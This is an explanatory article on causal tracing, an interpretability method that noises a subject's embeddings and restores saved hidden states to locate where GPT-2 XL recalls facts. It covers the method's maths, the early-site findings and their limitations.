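# Causal tracing with noised subject embeddings: locating factual recall in neural networks

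## What is a factual association, and where in a transformer could it be stored?

Causal tracing is an experimental method in interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It is used to find which of a network's internal states carry a given fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and developed it on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The experimenter hides the subject of a factual sentence from the network, puts back internal states saved from a run with the subject intact, and checks whether the network gives the right answer again.

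### Facts as triples

In this line of work, a fact, or factual association, is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. The standard example is (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, but it contains no explicit list of triples to inspect. Researchers therefore test for a fact by writing a prompt that gives the subject and relation but stops before the object, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and looking at the probability of "Seattle".

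*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) defines a model's knowledge by its outputs. By this convention, a model knows the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can correctly fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___". The definition leaves open what, if anything, the model understands about Dante.

Meng and colleagues needed facts that GPT-2 XL knows in roughly this sense. They let the model continue a text by always taking its most probable next token, and kept the text as a prompt if the right object appeared before any other capitalized word. Over the 1,000 prompts in their sample, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0%. The model therefore knows these facts only in the sense that it ranks the right answer first, usually with less than half of the probability.

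Triples of this kind also have a direction. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reversed statement, which puts Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits. Completing one prompt is also weak evidence of knowledge in any richer sense, because a single prompt cannot distinguish knowing a fact from reciting words by rote. Meng and colleagues draw this distinction on their project page, on the grounds that knowledge carries over to other contexts.

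### Inside the network: a grid of hidden states

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the network design that most language models use. A fixed procedure first cuts its input text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Names often break into several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men, nea.

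Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, called its embedding. In GPT-2, the embedding is the sum of a vector for the token itself and a vector for its position in the text. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL, and each layer produces a new vector for every token. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid, with the prompt's tokens along one side and the layers along the other, so a prompt of seven tokens has 7 × 48 = 336 hidden states, not counting the embeddings.

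The prediction comes from one cell of this grid, the last token at the last layer. Anything the network computes about the Space Needle at earlier tokens has to reach that cell to affect the prediction.

A layer does not build its hidden states afresh. It adds to the ones it receives. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The layer's attention module contributes a vector $a_i^{(l)}$, and its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) contributes a vector $m_i^{(l)}$. The new state is the old one plus both contributions:

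$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

If one applies the equation over and over, the final state of a token turns out to be a plain sum: its embedding, plus every attention output and every MLP output at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which layers communicate. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The additive structure is a gift to the experimenter, who can take one layer's contribution out of the sum and put in another.

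The two modules do different jobs. Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 25 attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a set of weights that settle how much token $i$ draws on every token it has access to. In simplified form,

$$a_i^{(l)} = \sum_{\text{heads}} \; \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W h_j^{(l-1)}$$

Here the weights $A_{ij}$ of each head add up to one over the positions $j$, and $W$ is a matrix that belongs to that head and fixes what gets copied. The MLP has no such sum over positions:

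$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma\!\left(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)}\right)\right)$$

The MLP takes the current vector of one token, rescales it ($\gamma$), multiplies it by a first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function ($\sigma$) to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It doesn't take the vectors of other tokens as input, so the vector for "Needle" can get information from the vector for "Space" only through attention.

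The condition $j \le i$ in the attention formula means that a token in GPT-2 XL can draw on itself and on earlier tokens but never on later ones. At "Space", the network has no access to the next word, so the text could still be about the Space Shuttle. The whole subject first becomes available at the last token of the name, which is why Geva and colleagues chose to study that position in 2023. If the network looks something up under the full name, it can do so there at the earliest. The lookup could also happen later, even at the end of the prompt, because every later token has access to the full name too.

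### What researchers believed in 2021

Hidden states exist only while the network runs, so a fact that persists from one run to the next must be stored in the parameters. A transformer has parameters in its embeddings, attention modules and MLPs.

The embeddings alone do not seem to hold enough information about a subject, and the layers add the rest. Geva and colleagues later took the 50 vocabulary tokens that score highest for a given vector and measured what percentage of them also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For GPT-2, the best of a subject's token embeddings reached 19.3% on average, while the hidden state at the last subject token rose to nearly 50% in the higher layers.

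The MLPs were the obvious place to look for stored facts, partly because of their size. A typical layer has about $8d^2$ parameters in its MLP and $4d^2$ in its attention module, where $d$ is the length of a hidden state, so the MLP holds about two thirds of the layer's parameters. The MLPs were also poorly understood. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly on small transformers without MLPs, and reported much less success with the MLP layers of ordinary models.

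The most influential proposal came from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They wrote the MLP, without its minor terms, as

$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$$

and observed that this is almost the formula for a kind of memory. Each row of $K$ is a key. The layer compares the incoming vector $x$ with every key and gets a number for each, large where the match is good. Each key has a partner, a row of $V$, which is its value. The output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by how well its key matched. On this reading a key might respond to a vector that stands for the Space Needle, and its value might push the prediction towards "Seattle".

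To find out what real keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers tended to respond to topics, such as television shows. The researchers also checked how often a value's top-ranked token matched the token that follows the key's top example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 on the match rate rose to 3.5%, thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%.

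The picture caught on, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the feed-forward layer in the same terms. But as evidence about facts it had gaps. Some keys responded to topics such as television shows, but nobody had tested a triple. A single memory also seldom determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every single memory in it. Most importantly, the evidence was mostly correlational. It showed which keys were active on which texts, but not how the network's answer would change if a key were switched off.

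In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a model that fills in a masked word using the text on both sides of it. For each fact, they scored individual neurons in the MLPs (one neuron for each key) by how strongly the probability of the right answer depended on them. They kept those that scored high across many wordings of the same fact, about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Suppressing neurons chosen for being highly active cut it by only about 1.5%.

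That is causal evidence, and it pointed to the topmost layers. But Dai and colleagues examined only the neurons at the masked position, where BERT predicts the answer, so they could not have found anything at the subject tokens. BERT also uses text in both directions, so the argument about the last subject token does not apply to it in the same way. Where a left-to-right model like GPT-2 XL stores factual associations was still an open question.

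### Total and indirect effects

Researchers usually looked for information inside a network with a probing classifier, a small second model trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the first model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. But Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that it may be there by coincidence and play no part in the network's own prediction. To learn which states matter, one has to change them and see what happens to the output.

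Their tool came from the statistics of cause and effect. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), explains it with a drug that has headache as a side effect. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through aspirin, which is the mediator. In an example with invented numbers, 70 of every 100 patients recover with the drug and 40 without it, so the total effect of the drug is 30 recoveries. If the patients don't get the drug, but each takes exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken while on it, 50 recover. The indirect effect, the part that works through aspirin alone, is 50 − 40 = 10 recoveries.

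Pearl shows that the direct effect is guaranteed to be the remaining 20 only in linear systems, where effects add up. Imagine a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and who recovers only if both are in the body. The total effect of the drug is a full recovery, but neither the drug nor aspirin works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. Neural networks are not linear, so an indirect effect measured in one is not a share of the total effect, and a part with no indirect effect of its own may still be necessary.

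A further obstacle with patients is that nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. But researchers can run the same sentence through a network as often as they like, changing a single word or internal value each time.

Vig and colleagues used this freedom to study gender bias in GPT-2 and related models. Given "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect is this change divided by the starting ratio. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set one neuron or attention head to the value it has when the word is "man", and recorded how far the ratio moved. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, which suggests that a few parts of a network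 can, at least sometimes, account for a behaviour of the whole.

Replacing a value with one from another run is also more precise than deleting it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The network's internal values reflect that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing some of them may prevent the answer "Rome" by removing any of this information. Substituting values from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

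Yonatan Belinkov, who worked on the gender-bias study, was also on the team that extended mediation analysis to factual recall. There the hidden states are the mediators, and the cause under study is whether the subject is legible. An MLP at the last subject token might produce the fact, which attention would then carry to the end of the prompt. Or attention might carry only the subject's identity forward, and MLPs at the final token might supply the answer. Or the fact might be spread across so many hidden states that no single one matters much. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) describes something close to the second route for questions with several right answers, in which attention passes subject information to the last token and MLPs there use it to promote the answers. The experiment tested which hidden states, at which tokens and in which layers, are enough to bring back "Seattle"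 once the words "Space Needle" have become unreadable.

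## How does the corrupt-then-restore procedure work?

The procedure runs one prompt through the same network under three conditions. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL receives "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random numbers to the embeddings of the subject's tokens only. The restored run uses the same noised embeddings, but the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one token and one layer with the one saved from the clean run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises from its level in the corrupted run, that single state carries enough of the lost information to help recover the prediction.

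Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, reproduces this example with public code and prints the network's top predictions. In the clean run, "Seattle" has a probability of 97.6%. Adding noise to the subject lowers this to 2.6%, just behind "Los" and "San" and just ahead of "Toronto" and "Chicago". All ten top predictions are names of North American cities or words that could begin one. So the noise hides which landmark the prompt is about, but the words "is in downtown" still lead the network to predict a city. The experiment therefore mainly traces information about the subject.

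### The algorithm

Take a prompt of $T$ tokens, a network of $L$ layers and the right answer $o$, and count the embeddings as layer 0.

1. Run the network on the prompt. Save the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ for every token $i$ and layer $l$, and record the probability of the answer, $P[o]$.
2. For each subject token, draw a vector of Gaussian noise with mean zero and add it to the token's embedding. Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the token embeddings.
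3. Run the network from these damaged embeddings and record the probability $P_*[o]$.
4. Choose a token $i$ and a layer $l$. Run the network from the same damaged embeddings as far as layer $l$, overwrite the state at token $i$ with the saved $h_i^{(l)}$, and compute the remaining $L - l$ layers as usual. Record the probability $P_{*,\,i,l}[o]$.
5. Repeat step 4 for every token and every layer.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with fresh noise, ten times in all, and average the results.

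Steps 3 and 4 have to use the same noise draw, or the difference between their results would partly reflect differences in the noise. After the overwrite in step 4, the experimenter doesn't intervene again. In the next layer, the token's MLP processes the clean vector together with whatever attention brings in from damaged tokens, and later tokens can use the clean vector through attention. The restored state therefore has to affect the output while most of the network's other states are still damaged.

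A 10-token prompt in a 48-layer network has 480 cells, so ten noise draws take 4,800 restored runs, plus one clean run and ten corrupted ones. A thousand such prompts take 4.8 million restored runs, but each is a single forward pass with no training. For *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) needed about twelve hours on one graphics processor to trace 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

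Arora's notebook is an easy place to start. It uses pyvene, a Python library for interventions on neural networks, and traces the Space Needle prompt in GPT-2 XL in about a minute, partly because it uses one fixed noise draw instead of the ten that Meng and colleagues use. The original code, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), is also public and includes a notebook that users can adapt to trace any statement.

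### Total, indirect and fractional effects

The total effect is the probability that the noise takes away, and the indirect effect is the probability that one restored state brings back:

$$TE = P[o] - P_*[o] \qquad\qquad IE_{i,l} = P_{*,\,i,l}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Averaging over many facts gives the average total effect (ATE) and, for each cell, the average indirect effect (AIE). Prompts differ in length, so their token positions don't line up, and researchers group tokens by role before averaging: the first, middle, and last subject tokens, the token right after the subject, any further tokens, and the last token of the prompt.

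Many later studies report a fraction instead:

$$F_{i,l} = \frac{IE_{i,l}}{TE}$$

A value of 0 means that restoring the state had no effect, and 1 means that it fully reversed the loss caused by the corruption. Hase and colleagues use this version to put facts on a common scale. Park and Jo follow the three-run procedure from 2022 in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), but divide by the total effect because this effect varies widely between models.

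For a prompt about the city of the Space Needle, Hase and colleagues report that GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. To use invented values for the restored runs, suppose that restoring the state at the last subject token in a middle layer raises the probability to 0.600, and that restoring the state at the last token of the prompt in an upper layer instead raises it to 0.300. The indirect effects are then 0.599 and 0.299, or 65% and 32% of the total effect.

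For this one fact, the two measures must rank the states the same way because they differ only by the divisor 0.922, but they can disagree over several facts. As an invented example, the network might barely get a second fact right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.120 in the clean run, 0.020 in the corrupted run, 0.031 with state A restored and 0.111 with state B restored.

| | Total effect | Indirect effect, A | Indirect effect, B | Fraction, A | Fraction, B |
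|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (restored values invented) | 0.922 | 0.599 | 0.299 | 65% | 32% |
| Second fact (all values invented) | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.091 | 11% | 91% |
| Mean | 0.511 | 0.305 | 0.195 | 38% | 62% |

State A wins on the average indirect effect and state B on the average fraction. The plain average gives each fact a weight in proportion to its total effect, so the Space Needle counts about nine times as much as the second fact, while the average fraction counts them equally. (Dividing the AIE by the ATE at the very end would not change the ranking. The division has to happen fact by fact.)

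This also happens with real prompts, to a lesser extent. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) traced a mixed set of 1,000 prompts, about a third of them chosen as facts the model had memorised. Those facts dominated the plain average. With equal weights, the peak at the last subject token weakened.

Weighting facts equally by dividing by each one's total effect makes the ratio unstable when that effect is tiny. The total effect can also be negative. Among 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues found 22 for which noise on the subject made the right answer more likely. They divide by the absolute value of the total effect and cut off any result above 1 or below −1, because they reason that a restored state should not bring back more than the noise removed. But this is arithmetically possible, so the cut-off may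 also hide some real effects.

Both measures use probabilities, which are not proportional to the raw scores (logits) that a network computes for its possible next tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Adding 2 to the score of "Seattle" would raise its probability from the Space Needle's corrupted value of 0.001 to only about 0.007, but from 0.27 it would rise to 0.73. A state that contributes modestly to the answer can thus look almost irrelevant in a trace. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one.

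### Cells with a known result

The last layer of the grid needs no experiment. The prediction depends only on the last token's state at that layer, so restoring this state brings back the clean prediction, and the indirect effect equals the total effect. Restoring any other state in the last layer has zero effect, because no later computation uses it.

Restoring the last token's embedding also has zero effect if that token is not part of the subject, because the noise never changed it. The effect along the last token's row must therefore rise from zero at the embedding to its full value at the final layer. This design partly explains the late site, a group of strong states near the top of that row, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising. The experiment can still show where the rise begins, and so by which layer the last token has collected the information required for the prediction.

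If the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding removes all of the noise and reproduces the clean run, so the effect at that token starts at 100% by construction. When the subject has several tokens, restoring the last one leaves noise on the others, so a strong effect there is a real finding. Tokens before the subject always have zero effect in a left-to-right model because the noise cannot reach them.

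### Enough to restore the answer, or needed for it?

A restored run tests whether one clean state is enough to bring the answer back while the rest stays corrupted. It does not test whether that state is necessary. To test that, the experimenter starts with a clean run, knocks out one state and measures how much the answer's probability falls. Knocking out can mean inserting the state's corrupted value or, as in one of Hase and colleagues' checks, setting MLP outputs to zero.

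Restoring a part and knocking it out can give conflicting results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If the answer needs two parts at once, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but knocking out either one removes it. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but knocking one out has no effect because the other is still there. Causal tracing relies on restoration, so it is good at finding parts that can substitute for one another but poor at finding parts that only work together. The tokens of a name may well work only together in the earliest layers, before attention has combined them, because neither "Space" nor "Needle" alone identifies a tower in Seattle.

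Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the gap between the tests. Write $P_{\text{out}}[o]$ for the probability of the answer in a clean run with the state at token $i$ and layer $l$ set to its corrupted value. Then

$$\underbrace{\left(P[o] - P_{\text{out}}[o]\right)}_{\text{loss from knocking out}} - \; IE_{i,l} \;=\; P[o] - P_{*,\,i,l}[o] - P_{\text{out}}[o] + P_*[o]$$

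The right-hand side is the interaction between the state and the rest of the network. If the answer has probability 1 when it survives and 0 when it doesn't, the interaction is +1 when both parts are necessary and −1 when either is enough. It can be large in practice. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both tests. The correlation between the rankings was 0.996 on a grammar task in which the clean and corrupted sentences differ by one singular or plural word, but only 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on a task about comparing years. They also prove an upper limit on the interaction. The limit grows with the distance that the corruption moves the state and the rest of the network. Adding noise to a whole name is a substantial change, so a map of needed states could look quite different from a causal trace.

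A strong effect at one layer also doesn't show that this layer computed the information responsible for it. A hidden state is a running sum, so restoring a clean one also restores everything that earlier layers computed at that token. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer produces the answer from the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover the answer, although the network also needs the head. To separate the contributions, Meng and colleagues also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, over several neighbouring layers at a time.

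Each result in the grid comes from restoring one state while the rest of the network runs from the same corrupted input, so the grid doesn't show what restoring two states together would do. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that intervening on one site at a time generally cannot reveal whether an effect would survive a change elsewhere in the network. Testing that requires changing two sites at once. When they did this for a pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, altering the earlier head changed the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. An effect therefore sometimes survives such a change, but a standard causal trace doesn't test for this.

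### Which facts enter the sample

Researchers trace only facts that the model already completes correctly, because there is little to destroy or restore if the clean run doesn't produce the right answer. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts, and both they and Hase and colleagues drew their facts from it. Hase and colleagues had GPT-J continue each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and kept the 32.6% of facts for which the right answer appeared in the first 36 tokens.

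The filter leaves out every fact the model gets wrong, even when the right answer is a close second. Causal traces of the remaining facts therefore describe only correct completions and can't explain how a model arrives at a false answer.

A bigger problem is that the filter keeps prompts the model can answer correctly without remembering the fact. Given "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of", GPT-2 XL answers "Italy", which anyone could guess from the name. Saynova and colleagues checked the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and found 510 where a shortcut based on the name or the prompt's wording could explain the answer. About 365 prompts concern subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that the model has probably not memorised the fact. Only about 478 prompts passed both checks.

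Some of the problems with the prompts come from letting the model continue the text until just before the answer. The resulting prompts are fluent, but one that ends in "plays the sport of ice" makes "hockey" predictable whoever the subject is. Eight prompts contain the word "not", so the supposedly correct answer makes the sentence false.

To see whether this affects the traces, Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of 1,000 prompts for GPT-2 XL. For memorised facts, they required a well-known subject, a correct answer in at least five phrasings, and no sign of a shortcut. The traces for these facts had a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. For guesses, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. For prompts that allowed a shortcut, such as those about invented people whose names hint at the answer, no position stood out. A mixture of the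 three kinds still showed the peak at the last subject token, although two thirds of its prompts came from sets that did not clearly show it on their own.

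## What did the first experiment find in GPT-2 XL?

Meng and colleagues did not sort their 1,000 prompts in this way, so their averages probably mix remembered facts with guesses and shortcuts. Adding noise to the subject lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Almost a third of the original probability remained, presumably because the rest of the prompt still narrows the options.

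Restoring a state can recover up to 95 points on the Space Needle prompt but fewer than 19 on the average prompt, so an effect of even a few points is substantial.

### The early site

The averaged grid has two areas with strong effects. One is the late site, which the design of the experiment partly explains. The other is at the last token of the subject, in early to middle layers. Meng and colleagues call this second area the early site and present it as a new discovery.

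The effect at the early site peaks at layer 15, with an AIE of 8.7 points. Layers are numbered from 0 to 47, so this is the sixteenth layer, a third of the way up. Restoring one vector, while noise still covers the whole subject at the input, recovers almost half of the average total effect. This is evidence against the idea that a network spreads its information about a subject so thinly that no single hidden state matters much.

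It is less clear what the restored vector contains. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject comes before the words that indicate a city should come next, so the state at "Needle" can't depend on them. The state may hold several properties of the Space Needle, including its city, or little more than a clean record of which landmark the prompt is about, which later layers then use to find the city. Restoring either would help bring back "Seattle".

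The layer where restoring a state has the largest effect need not be the layer where the network retrieves the fact. A state at layer 15 contains everything that the layers up to that point have added at its token, but other tokens can draw on the restored version only from layer 16 onwards. Restoring a lower state lets more layers use it, but it contains less of what the network works out about the subject. A higher state may contain more, but by then attention has already carried damaged information to the later tokens. The effect is largest where these two tendencies balance.

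The early site does not depend on where the noise ends. Meng and colleagues checked this because the last subject token is also the last token that receives noise, and any token in that position might show a strong effect. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects shrank somewhat, which they attributed to the model losing some information about the relation, but remained concentrated at the last subject token.

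### MLP and attention outputs

Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring the output of a single module generally had a negligible effect, and they concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers. So they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time and assigned each result to the layer near the middle of the ten.

At the last subject token, the AIE of these windows peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs, at layer 17, and at only 1.6 points for attention. Attention had a larger peak at the last token of the prompt, around layer 32, where restoring it raised the average probability of the right answer from the corrupted value of 8.47% to 16.5%. That is an AIE of about 8.0 points, more than the MLPs reached at the subject. Attention therefore has a large effect on the prediction, but mainly at the last token, where the network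 produces its answer.

The table lists the peaks alongside the average of each prompt's best result. Values are percentages, except for the AIE, which is in percentage points.

| Restored | Place of the peak | AIE at the peak | Average probability of the answer at the peak | Average of each prompt's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 | 17.2 (calculated from the AIE) | 19.5 |
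| Ten MLP outputs | last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 | 15.0 | 23.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 (calculated) | 16.5 | 19.4 |

The first row gives the best result at the last subject token only, because the best result over the whole grid would always come from the final state of the prompt's last token.

### Why the best results average more than the best cell

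The last column is higher than the one before it in every row. This has to do with the order of two operations. To find the peak of the averaged grid, one averages each cell over all prompts and then picks the highest cell. To get the last column, one picks the highest cell for each prompt and then averages. If $P_n(c)$ is the probability of the right answer for prompt $n$ with cell $c$ restored, and there are $N$ prompts, then

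$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_c P_n(c) \;\ge\; \max_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P_n(c)$$

The two sides are equal only if the same cell is best for every prompt. In an invented example with two facts, restoring layer 12 brings the first answer to 30% and the second to 10%, and restoring layer 18 does the reverse. Each layer then averages 20%, but the best results for each fact average 30%. Chance also raises the last column, since each cell is based on ten noise draws and picking the highest cell favours those with lucky draws.

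The gap grows as prompts differ more in where their best cell is. For single states it is only about 2 points, so a layer near 15 must be close to the best choice for many facts, at least among the states at that token. For attention windows it is about 3 points, even though the search for the best window covers every position in the prompt. For MLP windows it is 8.6 points. In a typical prompt, some window of MLP outputs restores most of what the noise removed, but its location varies a good deal between prompts. The averaged map therefore makes the role of the MLPs look weaker and more uniform than it is in individual prompts.

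### A number that doesn't fit

The published figures for the hidden state at layer 15 conflict. In the main text, Meng and colleagues report an AIE of 8.7 points, which added to the corrupted value of 8.47% gives a restored probability of about 17.2%. In the appendix, they report a restored probability of 15.0%.

Comparing versions of the paper does not resolve this. An early version and the published one both give 15.0% in nearly the same sentence of the appendix, so the figure is not a misprint from the last round of revision. The appendix also gives 15.0% as the average for MLP windows around layer 17, which is correct there because 8.47 plus 6.6 is 15.0 within rounding. Most likely, the MLP figure was repeated by mistake in the sentence about single states, but this is a guess that only the underlying measurements could confirm. If 15.0% were correct for single states, their AIE would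 be 6.5 points, or 35% of the average total effect instead of 47%. The early site would still be there, but a single state would have no more effect than a window of MLP outputs.

### Facts that break the pattern

Meng and colleagues show several exceptions that the averages hide, but they start with typical traces for three people, a company and a brand. In all five, the MLPs at the last token of the name matter most. For NTFS, a file system developed by Microsoft, the MLP outputs at the last letter also matter most, although the name is just a string of letters.

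In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, however, the decisive token is "Windows", not the last words of the name, though some information also seems to pass through attention at "Media". When the model has to recall that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, restoring a state at "Mitsubishi" has a strong effect, but restoring one at "Electric" makes the right answer less likely. The prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depends mainly on the word "Madame".

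In each of these cases, the early part of the name is enough, or nearly enough, to guess the answer. "Windows" points to Microsoft whatever product follows, and "Madame" suggests France, so the model may never have looked up anything about Madame de Montesson in particular. Saynova and colleagues later classed answers that can be guessed from a name as shortcuts. On that view, these prompts are poor tests of recall and barely weaken the general finding. But they also suggest another description of the finding, which the averaged grid fits as well. The important position may be the first one at which the model has enough information to answer, which for most names happens to be the last token of the name.

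In the remaining exception, no token in the subject is decisive. The prompt is about which instrument someone plays, and the model correctly predicts the piano, but with low confidence. Restoring any window of MLP outputs within the name does not recover this answer. The model seems to be guessing from the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt.

Meng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such exceptions are. The large gap between the best MLP windows and the averaged peak suggests the exceptions are not very rare, though variation in the best layer would also widen the gap.

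### The comparison with integrated gradients

Each cell of a causal trace requires its own forward passes. A cheaper way to estimate the importance of a network's parts is to use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one changes an internal value slightly. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds up such measurements on the way from a neutral baseline to the actual value. For a hidden state $h$ with baseline $h'$, the usual formula is

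$$IG(h) = (h - h') \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_h P[o]\big(h' + \alpha\,(h - h')\big)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The result has one number for each entry of $h$.

Meng and colleagues approximated the integral in 50 steps for every hidden state, MLP output and attention output on the five prompts with typical traces, then plotted the length of each resulting vector. The maps were scattered and showed neither the importance of the last subject token nor the role of the middle-layer MLPs, so the researchers concluded that causal tracing is more informative.

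The comparison shows that not every importance measure finds this pattern, but it can't show which of the two methods is right about the network. The researchers chose the prompts for their clear causal traces and judged the gradient maps by whether they showed the same pattern. The methods also measure different things. Integrated gradients, like knocking out a state, normally tests a state in an otherwise intact network, so it may give a low score to a state that others can replace. The gradient maps also used vector lengths, which have no sign, so they could not separate states that favour the right answer from states that work against it.

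### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues used the traces to propose how GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. At the last token of the subject, each MLP in the middle layers receives a vector that encodes the subject and produces an output that encodes memorised properties of it. These outputs add up in the running sum. Attention in higher layers then copies the total to the last token of the prompt, where the network makes its prediction. Meng and colleagues call this the localized factual association hypothesis because it places the fact in the MLPs, in the middle layers, and at the last token of the subject.

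The paper presents this as a hypothesis, but on their project page, Meng and colleagues present the localization as a discovery and place factual associations in the MLP parameters. The difference matters because causal tracing never changes a parameter.

The claim about the token follows most directly from the measurements. States at the last subject token had strong effects on average over 1,000 prompts, and the check with an extra noised token supports this. There were exceptions, so the pattern is only a tendency.

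The experiment locates the layers less precisely. It found a broad peak around layer 15 for single states and around layer 17 for MLP windows. The peak for single states partly depends on how many layers are left to use the restored vector, and a window of ten layers can't single out one layer.

Restoring the saved MLP outputs at a token recovers the answer about four times as well as restoring the attention outputs there. It is an inference that the MLP outputs consist of memorised properties. They could instead help the network identify the subject, for instance by combining the pieces of a name into a representation of one person, which would also help restore the answer. The researchers severed the MLPs in a separate test to strengthen the case for their role, and edited the MLP weights directly to find out whether facts are stored there.

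The last step, in which attention copies the information forward, rests on the early site at the subject and the strong effect of attention outputs at the end of the prompt. Information does have to move between these positions through attention. But restoring an attention output restores everything it contains, whichever tokens that came from. The trace therefore doesn't show whether attention copies the city of the Space Needle from "Needle", copies the identity of the landmark, or collects information from several tokens.

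Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well. They based this on a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that swapping neighbouring layers of BERT barely changes its behaviour. The traces fit the conjecture in so far as the effects extend over many layers and single MLPs matter little. But the BERT result shows only that its layers can work in a slightly different order. It doesn't show that one layer could store a fact in place of another even in BERT, let alone in GPT-2 XL. A causal trace can also at most suggest where training has put a fact, not where else it could be stored.

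The hypothesis covers only facts that fit the pattern of subject, relation and object. Meng and colleagues did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, which may have no subject token where a lookup could happen.

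## How much noise does the method need?

All the effects in the previous section come from one noise level, with a standard deviation (typical spread) three times that of the numbers in the token embeddings. Meng and colleagues use a multiple because embeddings differ in scale between models, so the same noise might swamp one model's embeddings and barely alter another's.

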